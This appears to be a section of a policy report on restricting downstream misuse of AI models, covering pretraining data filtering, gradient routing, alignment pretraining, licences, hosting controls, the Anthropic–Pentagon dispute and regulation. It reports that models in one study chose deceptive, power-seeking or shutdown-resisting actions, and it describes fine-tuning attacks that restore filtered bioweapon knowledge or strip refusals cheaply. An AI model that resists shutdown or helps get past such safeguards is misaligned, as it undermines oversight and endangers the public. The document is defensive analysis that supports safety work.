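Tamper-resistant training tries to make dangerous knowledge hard to recover from a model that has already learned it. A developer can instead remove the relevant texts before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. An attacker can restore suppressed knowledge just by training the model until it resurfaces, but adding missing knowledge requires finding texts that teach it and training on enough of them. Removing the texts may therefore constrain downstream users more effectively than suppressing what the model learned from them.

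### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce models that know little about biological weapons. Their full filter has two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A program searches every training document for these terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of documents pass.
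2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and removes those it rates as likely to contain dangerous biology.

The word search costs almost nothing, and the classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search flagged, which was 8.4% of the main pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a final, higher-quality stage. For a third, they used the classifier in that final stage, which roughly halved the number of documents removed from it. These filters were deliberately broad. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the precision of the biology classifier at 44%, so more than half of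 what it flags is harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on topics close to bioweapons. These questions are easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that shows the model one answer at a time and measures the probability the model assigns to it.

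On the harder version, the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. On the ordinary version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breaking, the rerouting defence described earlier, so circuit breaking hid the knowledge more completely at first. Filtering caused no noticeable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

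The advantage of filtering appeared when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models' scores. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on triage notes is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

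A hostile party that has the data can still restore the missing knowledge cheaply. O'Brien and colleagues' four attacks took a total of 17 hours on two processors, or less than ten processor-hours each. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the experiment as showing that about 10,000 training steps are enough to recover the lost performance, and they estimate the cost at under $100.

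O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not a lot. They expect data to be the bigger obstacle, because the documents and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. This argument weakens as the data become easier to get, and attackers can share documents as easily as they share altered models.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models with up to 3 billion weights, leaving out viral proteins. Such models learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences, and biologists use them to estimate the effects of mutations. Leaving out viral proteins made the largest model worse at predicting the effects of mutations in those proteins, but not in others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored its performance for $47 to $79. The sequences came from a public database, so an attacker wouldn't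 have to collect any data. The developers of at least two open biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, have left out viral data as a safeguard.

### Does the protection grow with the model?

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a filter that removes individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Models can learn a lot from fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from occasional quotations in English web pages. A document filter has to discard a great deal of harmless text to remove such fragments.

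Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. At that size, the model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For the model trained with whole documents filtered out, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps widened with model size, because ordinary models gain more medical knowledge as they grow than filtered models do.

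A widening gap isn't necessarily more work for an attacker to close. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for proteins, but they gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, one step makes the model worse at predicting the medical documents that filtering removed. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to make each model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The unlearning method, RMU, pushes a finished model's vectors for medical text towards a random vector.

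| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression multiplied the number of tokens the attack needed by 20 in the largest model, to 2.09 million, but that is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. The share was 0.017% for the smallest model, so the attack needed slightly less data relative to pretraining in the largest model. Suppression also made the models somewhat worse at answering questions about biology, the subject closest to medicine.

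These figures are far below the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, probably in part because the tests differ. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, but it needs specific facts to answer questions about them. A developer that reports how many tokens its filter withstands should therefore report what it counted as recovery.

### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

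OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the pretraining data of its open-weight model gpt-oss, cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. To test whether this had an effect, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. They trained both models to stop refusing. If the filtering had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology, but its scores were about what its general ability would predict.

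This is weak evidence against thorough filtering, because halving a dataset is very different from emptying it. If 20 documents state the same fact and a developer discards each with probability one half, the chance that none survives is about one in a million. The comparison also involves two models that may differ in other ways, but it does show that a developer can't assume a filter worked just because it removed a lot of text. Outsiders can rarely check, because developers who mention filtering don't publish how they did it or how well it worked, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

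Wallace and colleagues also attacked gpt-oss, assuming an adversary with millions of dollars to spend on computing. They used reinforcement learning to train it on biology tasks with a web browser. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused, but it still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on most of the biology tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the retrained model also stayed below the company's "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The result is for one model in August 2025, and a stronger model with the same filter could cross the threshold.

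### Documents, search tools and reasoning

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models use the missing knowledge when a prompt supplies it. They wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

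O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right paper with a search tool can also read it, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing for a single fact in one abstract, but less so for a model that can search for dozens of papers, work out which ones matter and turn them into a plan, which a novice may not be able to do alone. Still, the browser-trained gpt-oss was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so access to documents doesn't supply everything an expert knows.

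Better reasoning could weaken the protection even without a search tool, because a model may be able to work out missing knowledge from harmless facts scattered through its training data. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved, and whether models that learn more from each example need stricter filters. Such models could pick up more from the documents a filter misses, and an attacker might need fewer examples to teach them the rest.

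As models get better at searching and reasoning, filtering will probably protect less against an attacker with access to the right documents. The encouraging results on scale don't rule this out, because they mostly measure how well a model predicts text unaided. Filtering should remain effective longest for knowledge that is hard to find and hard to deduce.

### Tendencies and knowledge with two uses

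Filtering works much less well for tendencies, such as writing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that these models weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. This is probably because a tendency requires no precise knowledge. A model needs particular facts, which appear in a small share of documents, to explain how to modify a virus, but it can be rude with ordinary words. Some models trained on filtered data were easier to trick into misbehaving, perhaps because they had seen too few examples of bad behaviour to recognise it.

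Missing knowledge doesn't cause the same problem for refusals, at least with token filtering. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. This only required distinguishing familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. But filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer that removes both subjects may struggle to make the model treat them differently.

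Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and that it has failed for some narrower scientific topics. But removing a whole field also prevents legitimate uses of that knowledge. A hospital could hardly use a model with no knowledge of infectious disease. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders share so much knowledge that it is still unclear whether any filter can separate harmful uses from legitimate ones.

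### Confining knowledge to removable parts

If some customers have a legitimate need for the dangerous knowledge, a developer could train one model with it and another without it, but that means paying for pretraining twice. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to get both from one training run by controlling which weights learn from which data. Shilov and colleagues' version reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject:

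1. When the model reads a text labelled as biology, the program computes the gradient as usual but sets it to zero for all the ordinary weights. If the gradient is 0.4 for an ordinary weight and 0.6 for a reserved one, only the reserved weight changes.
2. When the model reads a text labelled as something else, the program switches off the reserved weights. The rest of the network learns to work without them.
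3. When the model reads an unlabelled text, all the weights can change.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved weights specialise in biology, they also do most of the learning from unlabelled biology texts, so deleting those weights removes much of that knowledge too. A filter would have left those texts in the training data for the whole model to learn from.

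Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 85 to 92 million after filtering and 13 million after unlearning with RMU. Their method made training on other subjects about 6% less efficient.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can switch on any combination. When all the data was labelled, removing a module worked about as well as filtering the training data in models of up to 5 billion weights. When only half the data was labelled, a model of 800 million weights without the relevant modules predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model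 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through.

A developer releasing open weights would have to delete the modules first, since anyone who has the modules can switch them on. The remaining model resists fine-tuning about as well as one trained on filtered data, but Roland and colleagues tested this with only about half a million tokens and expect more training to restore some of the knowledge. They also warn that perhaps no method can separate a dangerous skill from a useful one if the two overlap heavily.

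*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to behaviour learned during reinforcement learning. Training changed only two groups of 16 added neurons in each layer, one to keep and one to discard. This might help with tendencies that data filtering can't remove, but the experiments used a model with only 135 million weights.

### Pretraining on examples of good conduct

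A developer can also try to shape a model's tendencies by adding training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from stories and articles about misbehaving AI. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of such text, then asked each to choose between a good and a bad action in situations involving deception, power or being shut down. For two of the models, they generated millions of documents about AI systems in similar situations, which made up about 1% of the training data. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any safety training.

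| Pretraining data | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column is the better evidence because it covers situations for which the researchers wrote no documents. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, which supports the view that filtering is a poor way to shape a model's tendencies. Adding them also lowered average scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

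The effect survived safety training and then harmless fine-tuning. When a prompt asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the safety-trained model with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. Further training on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions left these rates about the same, whereas Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity predicts a drift back towards pretrained behaviour.

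But it did not protect against harmful fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned, and no choice of pretraining data consistently helped.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that much less is enough to override such training, even in models with up to 110 billion weights. They continued a model's pretraining on 190 million tokens about a fictional shipping charter, whose rules sometimes require hiring a more expensive crew. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter later required a more expensive crew, the model followed it 90% of the time.

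The researchers repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the decisions, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. A lender's old loan files could easily contain that many decisions that conflict with a developer's principles, even if no one at the lender meant to change the model's values.

The form of later training also mattered. In another model, the charter documents raised compliance by 34 percentage points when the researchers fine-tuned it on written answers, but by only 8 when they used reinforcement learning without letting it reason first. Asking the model about its principles wouldn't have revealed the damage from the 164 decisions, because it still described the charter accurately and endorsed it about as often as before.

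## Licences, hosted access and legal duties

A developer who can't enforce a restriction through the model itself can still forbid some uses in a licence, or keep the model on a server and monitor how customers use it. Governments can also impose legal duties. These measures apply to different people and fail in different ways.

| | Licence on open weights | Terms for a hosted model | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
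| Whom does it bind? | Whoever accepts it; later recipients only if each person who shares the model repeats the terms | Customers with an account | Anyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to anything |
| How does a breach come to light? | Mostly through public model pages, journalists or complaints | The host can inspect prompts, outputs and fine-tuning data | Inspections, incident reports and victims' lawsuits |
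| What can happen next? | A lawsuit, or removal from a hosting site; existing copies keep working | The host refuses the request or closes the account | Fines, orders and damages |

### Licences that restrict use

Ordinary open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT let people use software for almost any purpose, whereas a behavioural-use licence forbids particular purposes. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), an early proposal from members of the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) initiative, argued that better models had made control over their use more urgent, and cited fears of deepfakes and machine-written fake news.

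Such a licence has to apply to people who never deal with the developer. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) describes a licence that requires anyone who shares the model or a modified version to include the same or similar restrictions in their own legal agreements. They must also keep the model card, the document that describes the model, and supply one at least as good for a modified version. If a software firm fine-tunes the model and sells the result to a lender, the firm's contract with the lender should therefore include such restrictions.

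Meta's Llama models have a custom licence that incorporates an acceptable use policy aimed at preventing harm. Two other terms protect Meta's business: according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), companies with over 700 million monthly users need a further licence, and nobody may use the model to optimise competing ones.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that other families handle restrictions differently. Gemma's model cards mention Google's separate list of prohibited uses. DeepSeek attaches restrictions to its main models, but its distilled models, which were trained on a larger model's outputs, carry the MIT licence and the terms of their original base models. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen,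 but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, and most Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence.

Only 21.2% of the 500 models had a use policy, not counting Qwen's, while 61.4% had a permissive licence. Qwen was the base for most of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand tracked in early 2026, so many people who adapt an open model probably never see a use restriction.

### Why licences are hard to enforce

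A developer that sues faces several obstacles. A licence for weights is usually a copyright licence, and copyright requires a human author. No court has settled whether weights qualify, and Chae and colleagues consider it unlikely. Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract, which requires the user's agreement. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website only links to, because users may not have noticed them. A use policy placed next to an Apache licence is weaker still, because the Apache licence already grants broad rights and does not allow further limits.

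The chain of agreements also makes the restrictions harder to enforce. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) cites an argument that licensees have no duty to enforce the restrictions against the people they pass the model to, and that the original developer can't sue those people itself. In the example, the developer has a reason to act against the lender but no contract with it, which leaves enforcement to the software firm, which has little reason to act.

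The same paper predicts that private companies will comply anyway, because a breach would expose them to legal risk. This is plausible for a hospital or a lender, but much less so for an anonymous user or a foreign army. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

Hosting sites can act on a licence breach without going to court, but someone has to notice the breach first. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face removed models related to Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, and that its staff publicly cited a section of the underlying project's licence as grounds for a takedown.

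### How restrictions get lost

Many breaches may go unnoticed because the restrictions themselves are no longer visible. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined 2.14 million public models on Hugging Face in October 2025. They traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 models that had ethical-use restrictions and no known parent, through up to ten steps of fine-tuning, merging and other changes.

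The share of descendants that still displayed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps, so about 35% would display one after two steps and 12% after four. An outsider could work out from public records which restrictions applied to 38% of models after one step and only 9% after seven, though the share didn't fall steadily in between.

These figures measure whether model pages display restrictions, not whether people comply with them. A restriction may still bind someone whose model page omits it, but a lender that wants to comply has to see the terms first.

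Software packages keep their licence terms more reliably than models do. A program names the packages it depends on, and their licences are recorded in machine-readable form. Fine-tuning produces new weights, and the parent model's terms appear with them only if the uploader restates those terms. A hosting site could fill the gaps by copying the parent model's licence, but Xu and colleagues found that this helps only if the site does it almost everywhere, because some model families begin with a model that has no stated terms. Requiring uploaders to declare terms worked better, even with moderate enforcement.

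Investigators can also try to establish a model's origin and history from its weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists methods for inferring which base model a derivative came from, and watermarks that remain detectable after someone modifies the weights. People can defeat both with some effort, but they make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators trace it afterwards. They probably work least well when one model was trained on another's outputs, because the two need not share any weights. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose such influences in a standard form.

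### What a host can control

Constraining downstream uses is much easier for a host, because every request passes through its servers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes how hosts could vet customers, look for dangerous material in fine-tuning data, limit the amount of training, and cut off anyone whose training has damaged the model's safeguards. Many developers already say they monitor customers' activity. Screening can miss harmful training data, so a host should also test the fine-tuned model.

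OpenAI offered fine-tuning in March 2025 but limited how much customers could do. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service also lets customers modify models. More than 1,000 organisations used the service in early 2023 and more than 18,000 by the end of that year, though many may never have fine-tuned a model.

A host that stores conversations for long periods to prove it is watching for misuse puts its customers' privacy at risk, which would especially worry a hospital. If regulators hold a host responsible for every model its customers modify, the host may stop offering fine-tuning.

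A developer can also begin as a host and release the weights later. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.AI released in 2026. Z.AI first had vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then opened hosted access more widely, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A developer that releases a model this way can stop at any stage before it publishes the weights.

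### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer has these controls only if it runs the servers or can see what happens on them. Anthropic makes a version of Claude for national security agencies, which use it through partner companies' platforms. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. The government version only gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic can't see. The order therefore calls the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit".

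In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted to keep two, which barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't address the surveillance AI had made possible. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree.

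Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

On 27 August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied the law on supply chain risks. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

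On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. The dissenting judge wrote that Congress intended the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

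The two courts also described Anthropic's technical power differently. In California, nobody disputed that the company has no access to its models once they are running in a national security system. The appeals majority wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that Claude might therefore fail when a defence system needed it. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company that can't reach a deployed copy can still train the next version to refuse. But training is a crude way to enforce these two limits, because the records a model is given to sort often don't show whether they belong to a mass surveillance programme.

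The dispute is a discouraging test of contractual limits. Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude, so it would have had to learn of a breach from the customer or the press. The customer could also punish Anthropic for insisting on the terms. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that the company says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, whereas its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million.

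However, the Pentagon doesn't seem to reject all such limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. The protection these terms give depends on who decides whether a use breaks them.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

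### When a modifier becomes a provider

Unlike a contract, a law can bind people who never agreed to its terms. The EU AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting it and, for models with systemic risk, evaluating it and reporting serious incidents. A downstream party can also become a provider if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a rule of thumb that the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

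Very little fine-tuning comes close to the threshold. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, restoring filtered knowledge about biological weapons took about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining, or roughly 1/600 of the threshold. The rule could therefore cover a company that largely retrains a model but miss someone who uses little compute to remove its safeguards.

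Another reason the hospital and the lender may have duties is that the Act classes emergency triage and credit scoring as high-risk uses. Whoever provides a system for these uses has obligations, no matter how little they changed the underlying model.

The EU AI Act may discourage developers from restricting how their models are used. Chae and colleagues note that a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence generally doesn't have to supply technical documentation to downstream companies, unless the model poses systemic risk. An open-source licence, as usually defined, can't restrict fields of use, so a developer that adds such restrictions may lose the exemption.

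### Whom to regulate

Williams and colleagues, who wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, compare three policies. Under the first, people who modify models would have duties of their own, such as registering, testing the modified model or reporting incidents. A regulator could then act directly against someone who removes a safeguard. But many people modify models, and the cost of compliance could drive small companies out of the market. Some modifiers also know too little about the original model to recognise what they have damaged.

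The second policy would make the original developer responsible for anticipating modifications. The developer would have to test what fine-tuning could do to its model, vet customers and leave a margin of safety. Many of these measures are impractical with open weights. Regulators would have far fewer companies to supervise, but they might have no power over a reckless modifier. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules forbid the parent from doing.

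Governments could instead rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. Courts can deal with harms that no regulator foresaw, but only after they happen, and a victim may struggle to prove that a developer's carelessness caused the harm.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and making any rules for original developers cover modifications. They would add duties for modifiers only if enough harm continued. Those duties would apply only if the original model was regulated and the modifier either had knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reasons to think the risk might be unacceptable. The modifier would have to register and show either that the risk was acceptable or that it had taken effective precautions.

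This test suits the problem better than a threshold based mainly on computing power. It would cover someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals with a small adapter, but would usually exempt a hospital that removed them by accident. However, waiting for evidence of harm could take a long time. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of a modification causing concrete harm, and suggest this may be because causation is so hard to prove.

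A government can also ban a particular kind of model. Williams and colleagues mention a British bill that would criminalise AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Applying such a ban doesn't require measuring how much computing the modification took.

### Guidance for open-weight developers

In November 2026, Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published more detailed voluntary guidance for developers of the most capable open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework asks developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into, not by how it behaves on release. It recommends that they simulate malicious fine-tuning and other tampering, then compare the result with what existing models and tools offer. It also asks them to set a lower threshold for treating a capability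 as dangerous than they would for a hosted model.

The developer then assigns the model to a zone:

- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, so the developer can release the weights.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with further precautions, such as staged release or access for vetted users.
- **Red:** The developer suspends the release.

Developers can't recall released weights, so under the framework, hosting sites and companies that deploy the model would check users' identities and monitor use, and everyone who adapts or hosts a model would have their own risk procedures. These measures are voluntary, and one of the framework's two authors develops models of the kind it covers. The framework leaves open who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm.
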